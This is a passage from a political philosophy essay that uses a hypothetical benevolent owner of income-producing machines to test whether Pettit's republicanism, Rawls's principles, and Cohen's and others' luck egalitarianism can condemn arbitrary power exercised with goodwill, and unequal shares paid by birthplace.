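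These scores are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, lists five ways a person's domination can vary even in a single choice, including how long the power lasts and how much trouble its holder would risk by using it. But his main objection to totals is that they leave out the traditional idea of a free person as someone equally free with others. He asks instead whether everyone has an adequate and equal range of choices, with adequate and equal safeguards. The tenant on the mountain does not have this, however well her neighbours are doing. In *Freedom in the Well-Ordered Republic*, Pettit (2025) makes the related complaint that Lovett concentrates too exclusively on the freedom of choices and should make room for the freedom of persons.

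Pettit needs the word "adequate" as well as "equal" because the owner's 1,000 residents are already equally at her mercy. It is less clear what he should tell the inspector if occasional visits would not adequately protect any of the ten tenants. Treating them equally would then deprive nine of them of the standing of free persons without giving it to the tenth.

### No masters, but unfair shares

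People's shares can be unfair even when nobody is at anyone's mercy. Under the two-district charter, every southerner has a secured share of 40,000, which is enough to live on without an employer. By Lovett's principle, this charter and the one that pays everybody 50,000 are about equally good, although under the two-district charter northerners get 50 percent more than southerners because of where they were born.

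Cotton makes this into a general objection. He argues that there are always several ways to minimise domination, and that they distribute money, work and leisure very differently. A government could free the apprentice from the baker's whims by giving her a basic income. It could also ban contracts that let him decide her hours and holidays, or encourage so many new bakeries that she could change jobs without losing out. Even the ban would permit very different contracts. A contract that denies her parental leave limits the baker's discretion as much as one that grants it, and so does one that bars her from promotion because of her race.

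He also imagines a custom of giving every homeless person one meets, polite or rude, whatever coins one is carrying and never anything more. Beggars do not have to charm anyone, so on Lovett's definition the custom leaves them undominated, though still destitute. This example is less convincing than the contracts. People who have only coins may well accept a bed from a man who expects obedience in return, and Lovett's total includes any domination they are likely to suffer this way. The custom therefore does not minimise domination, and a decent income would reduce it further.

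Cotton raises a harder case for this answer. Two people are equally poor, but one lives in a busy city where employers are hiring and the other lives in an isolated town that has lost its industry. Only the city-dweller is likely to give up her freedom for a humiliating job, so minimising domination seems to require a safety net for her but not for the townsperson, who has fewer ways out of poverty. A republican can reply that a moneylender or a relative may still come to dominate the townsperson. But the case for helping a poor person would then still depend on whether someone is around to exploit them.

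Kyle Swan, another critic, argues that republican freedom provides no basis for redistribution. His view is attractive because, if the problem is the baker's unchecked power over the apprentice, a law that checks that power solves it without anyone having to hand over money.

Pettit thinks that legal protection is not enough for people who lack basic resources. People who are homeless, hungry or urgently ill may have to take whatever a benefactor or an exploiter offers them, so he wants the state to guarantee social security, a basic education and access to a lawyer. He expects people to need a good deal of redistribution before they can pass the eyeball test. This seems right as far as it goes, because an apprentice with a strong legal claim against the baker still needs food while waiting for the hearing.

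Cotton reports that Lovett also has a different worry about relying on bans: a state that regulated labour contracts so closely would itself become a great source of domination. Cotton finds this hard to reconcile with Lovett's own definition, since officials who follow public rules for a public purpose do not have arbitrary power. He adds that collecting the tax for a generous welfare system might be more intrusive, because people have a reason to hide their income from a tax inspector, whereas badly treated workers often have a reason to call an inspector in. Cotton is right about officials who follow the rules, but whether they do varies from country to country. Where they don't, a republican should distrust officials who vet contracts as much as those who vet benefit claims.

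All this supports a floor under people's incomes, but the southerners already have one. To object to the gap above it, a republican has to show that the extra money will give the northerners power. It might, because together they receive 10 million a year more than the southerners. If they saved all of it for twenty years, they would have 200 million, four times what the whole community receives in a year. They could then buy up the southerners' houses and pay for every campaign against changing the charter. This gives a republican a good reason to worry about the two-district charter. But that reason would disappear if the charter stopped anyone from buying more than one house or paying for campaigns, and the southerners would still get 20,000 less because of where they were born.

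Pettit can accept that result. He describes his theory as egalitarian about relationships, not distribution. He also holds that non-domination is the only ideal a just state needs to guide it, so he cannot easily say that the southerners have a further claim of justice.

Lovett can more easily justify preferring the equal charter. According to MacGilvray, he cautiously concedes that other values can sometimes outweigh freedom from domination, for instance in bringing up children, and that the advantages of markets might count in their favour even if markets inherently involve some domination. If other values can outweigh non-domination, they can surely decide between two charters that limit domination equally well, and fairness would favour paying everyone 50,000. But Lovett would then have to say whether fairness is part of justice. If it is, a society can minimise domination and still be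 unjust. Otherwise, a society could be perfectly just while paying people by their place of birth forever.

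## Rawls on generous rulers and generous welfare states

Rawls can readily object to the charter that pays people by their place of birth. It gives the southerners 40,000 a year, while an equal division of the same 50 million would give them 50,000, so the inequality does not benefit those who have least. He also has concerns about the sole owner that no payment can resolve. His theory therefore seems to give grounds for objecting to both arrangements, but the case against the owner depends a good deal on the details.

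### The principles and their order

Rawls (2001) gave his two principles their final wording in *Justice as Fairness*, as quoted in Liberal Currents' *The Liberal Democratic Socialism of John Rawls*. The first gives every person the same claim to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", so long as everyone else can have the same scheme. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and satisfy the difference principle, which requires that they bring the greatest benefit to the least-advantaged members of society.

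The basic liberties include voting and holding office, free speech and assembly, freedom of conscience, personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. They do not include owning a factory, and Rawls thinks a just society might or might not leave factories in private hands. Fair equality of opportunity bans discrimination and also requires that two children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from.

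The order of priority works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only between words that share the first. Liberties come before opportunity, and opportunity before the difference principle. A government may not take away some people's votes to raise the incomes of the poorest, however large the increase, unless the country is so badly off that people could not make real use of their liberties.

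### Dividing a stock of goods

Section 14 of *A Theory of Justice* shows why it is only partly right to read these principles as a theory of outcomes with a list of rights attached. Suppose a crate of tinned food washes up on a beach where ten strangers are camping. None of them packed it or owes the others anything. They only have to decide who gets which tins, and they may as well go by need or divide them equally. Rawls calls this allocative justice, the division of a given stock of goods among particular people whose wants we know. He thinks it is the wrong model for a society, whose members produce the goods together and plan their lives around rules about what each will be entitled to.

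For a society, Rawls prefers a comparison with gambling. If the bets are fair, everyone joins in freely and nobody cheats, then whoever ends up with the money has it fairly. The final division of the money doesn't show whether the game was fair. Rawls adds that people must actually have played the game, since a division isn't fair just because a fair game could have produced it.

Just institutions could have produced the owner's thousand payments of 50,000, but her own decision produced them. So a Rawlsian can't approve of the payments just by looking at who received what, as someone with an outcome view could. Results matter to him earlier, when he compares whole sets of institutions, because the difference principle favours the set under which the worst-off can expect to do best. Once just institutions are running, he asks whether people are following the rules, rather than who has what.

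A defender of the owner might answer that her machines are like the crate on the beach, because no resident's labour goes into what they make. Perhaps, then, allocative justice does apply, and she divides the goods exactly as it would recommend. But the tins belonged to nobody, whereas the 50 million belongs to the owner before she gives it away. It is hers because the law makes it hers and the residents respect the law. O'Neill points out in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* that Rawls thinks a society's institutions set the rules of property and could set different ones. A Rawlsian will therefore first ask what justifies rules that give everything to one woman, and only then consider how she spends it.

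### Benevolent absolutism

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on how liberal countries should treat other countries, Rawls discusses a kind of government much like the king's, which he calls a benevolent absolutism. It honours human rights but denies its members a meaningful role in making political decisions. His short list of human rights covers the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some freedom of conscience, personal property, and the treatment of like cases alike. The king's subjects have these and a comfortable income as well.

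Rawls holds that other countries may not invade such a country, because it honours human rights, and that it may defend itself if they try. But he denies that it is well-ordered, so he excludes it from the society of peoples, his name for the countries that deal with one another on equal terms. He would still exclude it if the king doubled everyone's income, because his objection is not about income.

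The king could change this without giving up much power. Rawls also describes a "decent" hierarchical society, where people have no equal vote but the government has to consult the groups they belong to. Members may dissent, and officials have to take their objections seriously and reply conscientiously. If the king set up councils of this kind and ruled by a sincere idea of the common good, Rawls could well call his country decent. Pettit still could not call its people free, because a king who hears his subjects out and then does as he thinks best remains their master.

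But Rawls does not claim that a decent society is just. He is asking which governments a liberal country should tolerate, and he deliberately sets a low standard. By Rawls's own two principles, the kingdom is unjust however it distributes income, because its subjects have no vote and cannot hold the highest office. Rawls does not need Pettit's argument about what would happen if the king changed his mind, because the subjects already lack a basic liberty and would still lack it if the king were certain to rule well forever.

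It is less clear whether the two principles apply to the king's country at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, Rawls builds his theory from ideas he finds in the public culture of a democracy, above all that citizens are free and equal and should cooperate on fair terms. If nobody in the kingdom has ever thought of the subjects as free and equal citizens, Rawls has less to appeal to there than in a country that once had elections and lost them. Pettit's complaint about living at a master's mercy does not depend on a democratic culture, which is an advantage for anyone who thinks an ancient kingdom can be as unjust as a modern dictatorship.

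### What a generous welfare state leaves out

Late in his life, Rawls rejected what he called welfare-state capitalism, although readers have often taken him for the philosopher of the welfare state. A country with this system holds elections and may pay generous benefits. In a passage that O'Neill quotes, Rawls objects that the system allows such large inequalities in the ownership of land and productive assets that "control of the economy and much of political life rests in few hands". He adds that it does too little for equality of opportunity and that, above the social minimum, it has no principle of reciprocity, such as the difference principle, to regulate who gains from inequality.

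The political part of this objection concerns what Rawls calls the fair value of the political liberties. Beyond an equal right to vote, citizens who are equally able and equally keen to take part should have about the same chance of influencing policy or winning office, whether they are rich or poor. Rawls demands fair value only for the political liberties because people compete for political influence, so money that helps one side hurts the other. Religious liberty is different, since a rich neighbour's prayers do not make yours worth less.

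O'Neill illustrates the economic part by imagining a country in which a small elite makes every decision about investment and production, and the state then taxes and transfers until everyone has the same income. The elite still decides which jobs exist and what working in them is like, and the transfers cannot change that. O'Neill also suggests that transfers may do harm, because people who live on them may come to see themselves as passive beneficiaries. He is probably right about means-tested benefits, which single out the people who receive them. His claim is harder to believe about a universal payment, because everyone receives it and nobody is left to look down on the recipients.

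Rawls's remedy is a property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. Its laws would spread the ownership of capital widely and tax large gifts and inheritances, so that fortunes did not simply pass from parents to children. It would also keep private money out of politics, for instance by funding parties publicly. Rawls thought a liberal form of socialism, with democratically run firms competing in a market, could also satisfy his principles.

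If the owner's community became a property-owning democracy, each of the 1,000 residents might get a thousandth of the machines. The yearly 50,000 would then be a return on the resident's own property, and all the residents would share in deciding what to produce. But if 600 of them sold their shares to one ambitious neighbour, she would own just over 60 per cent, and the community would be well on the way to having a sole owner again. Spreading property once is therefore not enough. O'Neill makes the same point about a proposal by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to give every young American adult 80,000 dollars, paid for by taxing inheritances. The grant would give people a fairer start but do nothing by itself to stop capital from becoming concentrated again.

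Even the equal secured share does not fully meet this standard. The residents can enforce their claim to 50,000 in court, but the owner still has the machines, and within the charter she may decide what they make and whose trade they put out of business. In this respect her community resembles a very generous welfare state. But the residents control the charter on equal terms, a kind of political equality that Rawls found lacking in such states, and they could amend it to spread ownership of the machines.

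O'Neill doubts that fair value requires them to go so far. A welfare state might leave most capital with a few people and still limit campaign spending, fund parties publicly and keep corporate money out of elections. Rawls recommends such measures when he answers the socialist charge that equal liberties in a modern democracy are merely formal. Oddly, he never considers whether they could secure fair value under welfare-state capitalism. O'Neill concludes that the best case for property-owning democracy rests on the difference principle. Alan Thomas, in his book *Republic of Equals* (2017), has less faith in barriers between wealth and politics, because he expects the rich to find ways round them.

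The contrast between a welfare state and a property-owning democracy is also less sharp than Rawls suggested. He says that a welfare state redistributes income after people receive it, whereas a property-owning democracy spreads assets beforehand. Wilson, in a review of *Republic of Equals*, says he cannot see the difference, since a tax that comes before next year's transactions also comes after last year's. An inheritance tax takes wealth from people who already have it, just as an income tax does. The two systems are better distinguished by who controls the assets than by when taxes are due.

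### Free elections and a voluntary grant

Suppose the owner's residents have everything the king's subjects lack. They elect an assembly, speak and worship freely, and take their disputes to honest courts. The owner has one vote, gives no money to campaigns and lives on 50,000 like everyone else. Her machines are her private property, and no law requires her to pay anyone.

It matters why there is no such law. If the assembly could pass one next week and she would have to obey it, the residents already have a good deal of control over her that they haven't used. If the constitution forbids the assembly from interfering with her machines, Rawls would object to the constitution. A limit on what people may decide by voting reduces their political liberty, and he would accept it only for the sake of the basic liberties as a whole, which do not include owning the machines.

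The case is hardest for Rawls when no legal rule prevents the assembly from compelling the owner. Suppose she alone knows the code that starts the machines, and could shut them down permanently if the assembly tried to compel her. Every resident has every liberty on Rawls's list but still depends on her.

Fair value is the most promising ground for an objection. Suppose the assembly votes on whether to limit noise from the machine halls at night, and 600 residents support the limit while 400 oppose it. The owner tells a reporter that she would rather not have it. She makes no threat, but 150 supporters worry about their 50,000 and change sides, so the limit fails by 550 votes to 450. Rules about campaign money could not have prevented this, because she spent none. O'Neill's barriers between wealth and politics would stop a rich man from buying advertisements, but they would not stop an owner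 from swaying a vote just by stating a preference that people have reason to fear opposing.

If the residents trust her completely, her remark may carry no more weight than a neighbour's. But she still has a far better chance than anyone else of influencing policy, because she could always make an open threat, which would sway even residents who had trusted her the day before. The fair value of the political liberties concerns such chances, so a Rawlsian can object to her position before she abuses it. This objection is close to the republican complaint.

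The assembly might try to protect its votes by forbidding her to cut payments in response to them. But then a court would have to ask for her reasons whenever she made a cut, and residents could sue if she had made it because of a vote. The more thoroughly the law protected politics from her, the less discretion she would have. Fair value would not secure the whole payment, though, because she could still stop it out of boredom with giving, so long as the court believed that was her reason. And the law would give little protection if she could respond to any judgment by shutting down the machines.

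Fair equality of opportunity gives a weaker objection. If the owner inherited the machines from her father, then no other child, however gifted, had her prospects. But suppose she won them in a lottery that every resident entered on the same terms, and a new lottery will follow her death. The American philosopher Samuel Freeman, whom O'Neill criticises, thinks people of all income classes must have real opportunities to control capital, and a lottery with one winner in each generation hardly provides them. O'Neill thinks Rawls requires only that a person's class of origin not affect where she ends up. The lottery meets that requirement, although it leaves one resident with power over all the rest. O'Neill's reading is closer to Rawls's words, so fair equality of opportunity is not enough to make the case against the owner.

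Everyone's income is the same, but Rawls applies the difference principle to more than income and wealth. It also covers the powers that go with positions of authority and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of a society that allow people to feel their own worth. The owner has far more power than everyone else, and the principle allows this inequality only if it benefits those with the least. Under the equal secured share, the residents would have the same 50,000 without her discretion. Where that arrangement is possible, her discretion brings them no benefit, so the difference principle rules it out.

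If the only alternative is the smaller secured share, her power brings each resident an extra 20,000 a year. Rawls would have to weigh that gain against the residents' loss of authority and standing, but he never gives exact weights. The code makes matters worse, because if the residents have no way to secure any share, her discretion may be part of the best arrangement they can get. The difference principle would then permit it, and Pettit would find it hard to accept that this makes the arrangement just.

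The owner happens to do what a principle of reciprocity might require, but her community's institutions do not recognise any such principle. Rawls's principles apply to institutions, and those institutions guarantee the residents no income. On this view, her payments are a fine thing to do with her money but have very little bearing on whether her society is just.

That argument depends on Rawls's assumption that the principles of justice regulate institutions and not private choices, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected. As Wilson explains, Cohen criticized the talented worker who will produce more for the benefit of the poor only if he gets extra pay. Rawls seems to treat the extra pay as a necessary incentive, but Cohen replies that it is necessary only because the worker insists on it. If that insistence can make a society less just, then an owner's refusal to take more than anyone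 else can presumably make hers more just. Cohen was a socialist and would probably not have let her keep the machines, but someone who shares his view has a reason to count her generosity somewhat in the society's favor. A Rawlsian can credit her personally without thinking that her generosity makes the society more just.

Rawls's idea of the social bases of self-respect also applies here. O'Neill quotes his warning that large inequalities often encourage "deference and servility" among people of lower status and arrogance among those above them. The owner's residents may show no sign of this, and may even be cheerful and rather proud of her. But Rawls is concerned with the bases of self-respect that a society provides, and people can stay confident without them. The law treats a resident who draws her 50,000 by right as someone to whom the community owes a share. If the same sum depends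 on the owner's wishes, the resident has to find assurance of her equal standing somewhere else. Equal votes and honest courts may well provide it, so self-respect adds to the case against the grant without settling it.

### Pettit's complaint about goodwill

These objections concern how the owner's discretion affects politics, standing and the balance of advantages, not the mere fact that it leaves people at her mercy. Pettit thinks that Rawls generally overlooks this kind of wrong. In a passage from *On the People's Terms* that Moen quotes in *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*, Pettit argues that a society could count as well-ordered for Rawls just because the powerful "generally display goodwill towards others". As Pettit understands him, Rawls thinks that people have enough protection when interference with their liberties is unlikely enough. The owner is very unlikely to interfere, so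 her residents might count as sufficiently protected.

Rawls's method invites this suspicion. He begins with ideal theory, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that everyone is generally willing to comply with the principles of justice and that conditions are reasonably favourable. He leaves crime and aggression for later, under non-ideal theory. A philosopher who assumes compliance from the start may overlook whether people have any recourse without it, such as a court where tenants can sue a landlord who keeps their deposit.

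The best reply is that complying with a rule differs from being kind when no rule exists. A landlord in Rawls's ideal society returns the deposit because the law requires it and he accepts the law as fair. His tenant has a legal right to the money, whatever the landlord's character. No rule requires the owner of the machines to pay, so her community is not an example of Rawls's ideal society. Rawls also keeps penalties in that society. He argues in *A Theory of Justice* that even people who share a sense of justice may not fully trust one another, and that each will find it easier to do her part if she knows the state will make the others do theirs.

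Moen thinks the whole disagreement is about words. He borrows a method from the philosopher David Chalmers: strike out a disputed term and have each side restate its view without it. If two people disagree about whether a woman lied, but agree that she said something false that she believed to be true, they disagree only about the word "lie". Moen strikes out "domination", "robustly" and "political conception of justice" in the same way. He finds that both sides then make nearly the same demands: the state must give everyone the means and protection to exercise the basic liberties, and citizens must be ready to object when it fails.

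He has good evidence that Rawls did not rely on the goodwill of the powerful. Rawls warned that even the best institutions will fall into the hands of people hungry for power if other citizens retreat into private life. Pettit also has to rely on some people's virtue. He does not ask citizens to monitor the government constantly, but he expects them to speak up when they see a warning sign. Still, he relies on the watchfulness of people who could lose their own liberties, which differs from relying on the kindness of someone who could take those liberties away.

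Moen's translation of "robustly" is less convincing. His version requires institutions to protect people reliably enough for them to feel confident that they can exercise their liberties. But republicans are not after a feeling of confidence, which a slave with a very kind master might also have. Moen could answer that his version requires the protection to come from institutions, and the slave has no such protection. That requirement would be enough to condemn the owner's grant on both theories, at least if losing the grant would leave people without the means to use their liberties.

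He also gets agreement partly by comparing Pettit's theory with the least demanding view that Rawls counts as liberal, which secures the basic liberties and adequate means for using them but need not include the difference principle. Once the difference principle is included, Rawls and Pettit clearly disagree about the two-district charter. Rawls has a reason to call it unjust, while Pettit has to look for some way in which the northerners' extra money gives them power.

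The reply about complying with rules doesn't settle who can change them. Thomas, who combines Rawls's principles with Pettit's idea of freedom, worries that the well-off could use democratic procedures to take away what the law now gives the poor. He would put some economic rights into the constitution, where judges could protect them. Wilson objects that this limits what citizens may decide together, and that Thomas assumes judges would protect the poor better than legislators do. Wilson also doubts that the well-off could take these rights away in an otherwise just society, because they would need a majority to support them.

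Thomas suggests that the rich and the middle classes might join forces against the poor. Wilson grants this but denies that people dominate someone whenever they could combine to harm him. If that were domination, Thomas's constitution would not end it either, since a majority and the judges could also combine. Rawls can accept that much exposure to the will of others, provided that the people who would have to combine are citizens with roughly equal influence, unlike the owner, who can stop paying without persuading anybody.

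## An equal division imposed by an unaccountable distributor

Luck egalitarians have less reason than Rawls to care whom the owner must persuade. In their view, injustice consists in some people being worse off than others through bad luck, so a thousand equal payments seem just, whoever decided to make them. However, the theory's most influential version supports the owner less than this suggests.

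### What luck egalitarians want to equalise

According to Cohen (1989) in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, egalitarianism aims to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, meaning disadvantage that doesn't reflect the sufferer's own choices. He borrows a distinction between option luck and brute luck from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Option luck is the result of a gamble that a person could have avoided, so a man who loses his savings at roulette has no claim on anyone. All other luck is brute luck, and equality requires others to help someone who suffers from it, such as a woman born with a weak heart.

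Egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of. Dworkin chose resources, while others have chosen welfare, meaning enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. Cohen thinks neither is enough, and he imagines a man with two misfortunes. The man's legs are paralysed, and egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking how happy he is. He can move his arms better than most people, but they hurt badly afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine too, although his arms lack no ability. Cohen concludes that people should have equal access to advantage, which includes resources, welfare and perhaps other things. He admits that he cannot say systematically what counts as an advantage.

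Cohen speaks of access because he wants to leave room for choice. Louis has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs, and Cohen would give him nothing extra, because he chose to develop the taste. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and can't help hating fishing, which he could afford, so Cohen would subsidise his photography.

By this standard, equal payments are right only for people with equal needs. If the wheelchair and the medicine cost 20,000 a year, the man has 30,000 left while his neighbours have 50,000, so a luck-egalitarian owner would pay him 70,000. To do this for everyone, she would have to find out who could have avoided their troubles. Since nobody could overrule her findings, the residents would have one more reason to please her. Cohen acknowledges that such inquiries can be intrusive, imagining an official from the Ministry of Equality who asks,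 "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He treats intrusion as a reason to limit the pursuit of equality, but denies that it shows that egalitarians are equalising the wrong thing. For simplicity, all the residents have the same needs from here on.

### Just shares from someone with no right to set them

A luck egalitarian can treat the owner's power as Cohen treats intrusion. Cohen claims only that people should be as equal as other values allow, and living without a master may be one of those values. On this view, the residents' shares are just, but the owner has no right to set them.

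Two distinctions in Cohen's later work seem to support this answer. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he separates fundamental principles of justice from rules of regulation, which a society adopts after weighing everything that matters. Suppose a school gives bursaries to all children from the poorest postcodes, because checking each family's income would cost more than the bursaries. A poor child from a rich postcode gets nothing. The rule may be the best one available, but it is still unfair to her.

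According to Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, Cohen's main objection to Rawls's method is that Rawls asks which rules people would adopt for their common life and mistakes the answer for the principles of justice. In Johannsen's summary, Cohen regards justice as an input to the choice of rules, not its result. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rescuing Justice and Equality* adds that Cohen finds two competing concerns in Rawls's theory, equality and efficiency. If he is right, the difference principle may be a sensible rule, but it is a compromise between justice and efficiency.

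The residents have good reasons to prefer the equal secured share to the owner's grant, since they could rely on it and would not have to flatter anyone. A luck egalitarian can say that these are reasons for adopting the charter as a rule, and that the charter's distribution is no more just than the owner's.

Cohen's distinction between justice and legitimacy helps less. In *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*, David Miller traces it to a late article about what people do with shares that were fair to begin with. Suppose two friends have 100 each and bet it all on a coin toss. The loser agreed to every step, so he can't complain about how he ended up with nothing. Cohen suggested that such a result might be legitimate without being just. But he was discussing people's choices with their own money, and "legitimate" here doesn't mean that anyone has a right to rule. In the owner's case,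 by contrast, the shares look fair but the way they came about looks wrong. Caney gives clearer support because he explicitly separates the justice of a distribution from the authority to impose it.

Anyone who gives this answer must concede that if residents had campaigned for the charter in the name of justice, they would have been asking for something other than justice, however important.

Cohen probably could not call even the shares just. His 1989 standard is that people should have equal access to advantage, whatever they then choose to take. The owner lives on 50,000 by choice and could keep the whole 50 million next year, whereas no resident can get more than she decides to pay him. If she inherited the machines, her greater access is a matter of brute luck. By Cohen's standard, then, the community is unequal however modestly she lives.

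That inequality is still one of wealth. To isolate her power, suppose that nobody owns the machines and the woman only decides who gets paid. Her own 50,000 arrives automatically and she can't increase it. Anything she withholds from the others goes to waste. While she pays everyone, she has no more than they have. If an egalitarian still finds an inequality here, it must lie in her power or in what that power means for the others.

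### Counting power as an advantage

Since Cohen leaves his list of advantages open, a luck egalitarian can add power to it. The distributor has a great deal of power and the residents have none, through no choice of theirs, so the inequality between them is unjust. Cohen doesn't give this answer himself. Rawls, who was not a luck egalitarian, did count the powers of office among the goods a theory of justice must consider. Adding power to the list is attractive because it lets a luck egalitarian condemn both the distributor and the two-district charter on a single principle.

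Power over other people is an awkward addition to the list, however. Cohen says that having an "advantage", in his sense, need not involve being better placed than anyone else. A pair of glasses is an advantage because it helps the wearer even if everybody has a pair. But a person can have power over others only if those others are subject to it. Cohen also accepts Rawls's view that the pleasure of subjecting other people to a lesser liberty should not count in working out fair shares. If people have no claim of justice to that pleasure, it is odd to think that they each have a claim to a share of the power. Nor are the residents complaining that they have too little power over their neighbours.

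It seems better to count the residents' exposure to the distributor as a disadvantage. An income is worth less when someone else can stop it, and only the distributor's own income is secure. If she stopped paying, the residents would lose everything through a decision they did not make, which for them is brute luck.

In an example of Miller's, two people each have a bowl of unripe peaches. One waits until they are ripe, while the other eats them too early and enjoys them less. Luck egalitarians can accept the resulting inequality, because neither person's choice affected the other's peaches. Miller thinks luck egalitarianism becomes incoherent once it has to deal with choices that do affect what other people have. The distributor's choices are of this kind, since they affect what everyone has.

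Exposure doesn't capture the whole complaint either. A captain who could sink his ship with himself aboard is as exposed to drowning as his passengers are, but he has a power over their lives that they don't have over his.

Cohen's treatment of choice causes a further difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains, he denies that a religious believer's feelings of guilt are bad luck, even though she never chose her religion, because she would not choose to be free of them. A resident who adores the distributor might likewise choose to live under her if anyone asked him. By Cohen's reasoning, his dependence on her would then not be bad luck, so he would have no claim of justice against it. A republican would say that she is still his master, even though he likes her.

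Forst rejects this approach because he denies that power is a good to be distributed like income. His question about who gets to cut the cake suggests a reason. Anyone who hands out power in equal portions must have a power that isn't in any of the portions.

### A lottery for the position

Fair equality of opportunity could not rule out a lottery for ownership of the machines. A similar lottery for the distributor's position shows the limits of treating power as an advantage, as luck egalitarians can. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents has one ticket, and the winner becomes distributor for life.

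If everyone has to enter the draw, a luck egalitarian who cares only about equal chances will be satisfied. Cohen should not be satisfied, because he wants to extinguish the influence of brute luck on distribution. For the 999 losers, losing a draw that nobody could avoid is brute luck, even if the draw was not rigged.

But suppose that nobody has to enter. At first the residents control the machines together, with one vote each. Anyone may keep his vote or stake it in the draw, and all of them stake it. The losers took a risk they could have avoided, so their bad luck is option luck. In Miller's account, Cohen's principle permits inequalities that arise in this way and forbids people to correct them. Although the losers had a say in holding the draw, they now have no say in what the winner does, and they are as much at her mercy as if she had inherited the position.

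A luck egalitarian can object to the winner's power over some people. Children born after the draw never had a vote to stake, so their subjection to the winner is brute luck. A resident who had refused to gamble would still have his one vote, but he would face a neighbour with 999, which he didn't choose either. In any real community, a luck egalitarian would therefore have grounds to condemn the arrangement within a few years, but not on behalf of the adults who gambled.

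In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), which Miller quotes, Cohen himself worries that gambling could lead to differences in wealth so large that people could no longer live in "full community". He would forbid some of these inequalities for the sake of community, but says he doesn't know whether doing so would contradict justice. He would surely have had similar doubts about a winner who controlled her neighbours' entire income, rather than one who only had more money than they did.

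The residents could equalise power more thoroughly by taking turns as distributor. Suppose each holds the position for one day in every thousand, with the power to stop the machines for good. Over fifty years, each would be distributor for about eighteen days, so they would all have the same amount of power and spend the same amount of time under other people's. If power is simply an advantage to share out, it is hard to see what a luck egalitarian could object to, even though 999 people are at one person's mercy every day.

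Today's distributor might behave well for fear of what tomorrow's could do, which is more of a check than the sole owner faces. But that fear would not stop a distributor who was willing to shut down the machines and go hungry with everyone else.

Voting also divides power equally, but it doesn't have this result, because no voter can decide anything alone. So Forst's denial is too sweeping, since people can share power equally by having equal votes. But it matters whether each person has a part in every decision or sole control of a few, and one cannot tell which by adding up each person's power.

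### Equality as a relation between people

Relational egalitarians hold that equality is first a matter of how people stand to one another, so they would say that adding up was the wrong approach. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the case in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), the article that gave luck egalitarianism its name, and Samuel Scheffler has developed a similar view. Kok-Chor Tan (2008), in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, calls their position democratic equality. Its central idea is that citizens may impose on one another only arrangements that all of them can reasonably accept. On this view, shares matter because not everyone could reasonably accept a large enough gap between rich and poor. The distributor's position is objectionable whatever she pays, because she imposes her decisions without having to make them acceptable to anyone.

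Anderson also thinks luck egalitarians treat individuals badly. She says they would leave an uninsured driver who is hurt in a crash to bleed to death by the roadside because he chose the risk. They would treat a woman who gives up paid work to look after her sick father like someone who is merely lazy, since both chose to do without a wage. When they do help people, she says, they can express only pity, because people qualify for help by being inferior to others.

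Carl Knight replies, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, that none of the philosophers Anderson names would leave the driver to die. Dworkin favours a tax-funded public health scheme, and Philippe Van Parijs favours a basic income. Knight lets urgent need override the luck principle, though he might later bill a careless patient who could afford to pay. He would also pay carers more than the market does, since everyone benefits from their work. Tan protects the driver by applying the luck principle only to what remains once everybody has the means to meet their basic needs. These replies are sensible, but they imply that the luck principle is only part of what people owe one another. A luck egalitarian who concedes this for the driver's sake can hardly refuse on principle to add a requirement about power.

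Knight answers the charge of pity against luck egalitarianism by arguing that people who help the unlucky have no reason to feel superior, since the same thing could have happened to them. He adds that the state, not the better-off, decides who gets help, and that it does so from an impartial standpoint that represents the interests of all its citizens. In the distributor's community, the person in the better position does decide. She may well be impartial, but the residents can do nothing about it if she isn't. Knight's defence therefore works best where someone can hold the distributor to account.

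Relational egalitarians also complain that luck egalitarians consider individuals one at a time and miss the social side of equality. Tan answers that luck egalitarianism is meant only to explain why equal distribution matters, not to cover all of justice. He also thinks it should apply to institutions and not to natural facts. Eye color is a matter of luck, but no injustice arises until institutions give brown-eyed people better opportunities. The two-district charter ties opportunities to birthplace in much the same way.

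This focus on institutions makes Tan's version more critical of the original owner's position than Cohen's would be. If she inherited the machines, the property rules turned the luck of her birth into control over everybody's livelihood. Her generosity doesn't change those rules, though Cohen could still give her some credit for it.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that a luck egalitarian can accept the relational demand as well. As he formulates luck egalitarianism, a distribution is unjust if some people are worse off than others through bad luck, but injustice may have other sources too. On this pluralist view, equal distribution and equal standing are separate requirements. If power doesn't count as an advantage, the distributor's community meets the first requirement but not the second. The two-district charter fails to distribute equally, though it gives residents equal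 standing at least in their votes. The voluntary lottery is no longer a puzzle, because everyone's choice to gamble may justify the winner's better luck without making the losers her equals.

The lottery and the rota show what we would lose by adopting a single principle, even though it would be simpler. But like Caney, a pluralist has no single answer to whether the distributor's community is more just than the two-district one, because neither requirement determines its weight against the other.

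Knight also objects that democratic equality ignores all unchosen inequalities once everyone has a bare social minimum, including those that parents pass on to their children. The southerners' 40,000 is well above any bare minimum. His objection is less convincing against the version that Tan describes, since the southerners could reasonably reject a rule that pays people by birthplace. But their reason would be that nobody chooses where to be born, which is the luck egalitarian's reason. Relational egalitarians must either accept that reason or explain how the extra 20,000 damages the standing of southerners among northerners. They could accept it without giving up much. As Tan points out, Rawls also uses the distinction between luck and choice to work out fair shares, and only denies that it explains why equality matters.

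### Cohen's pattern and Pettit's institutions

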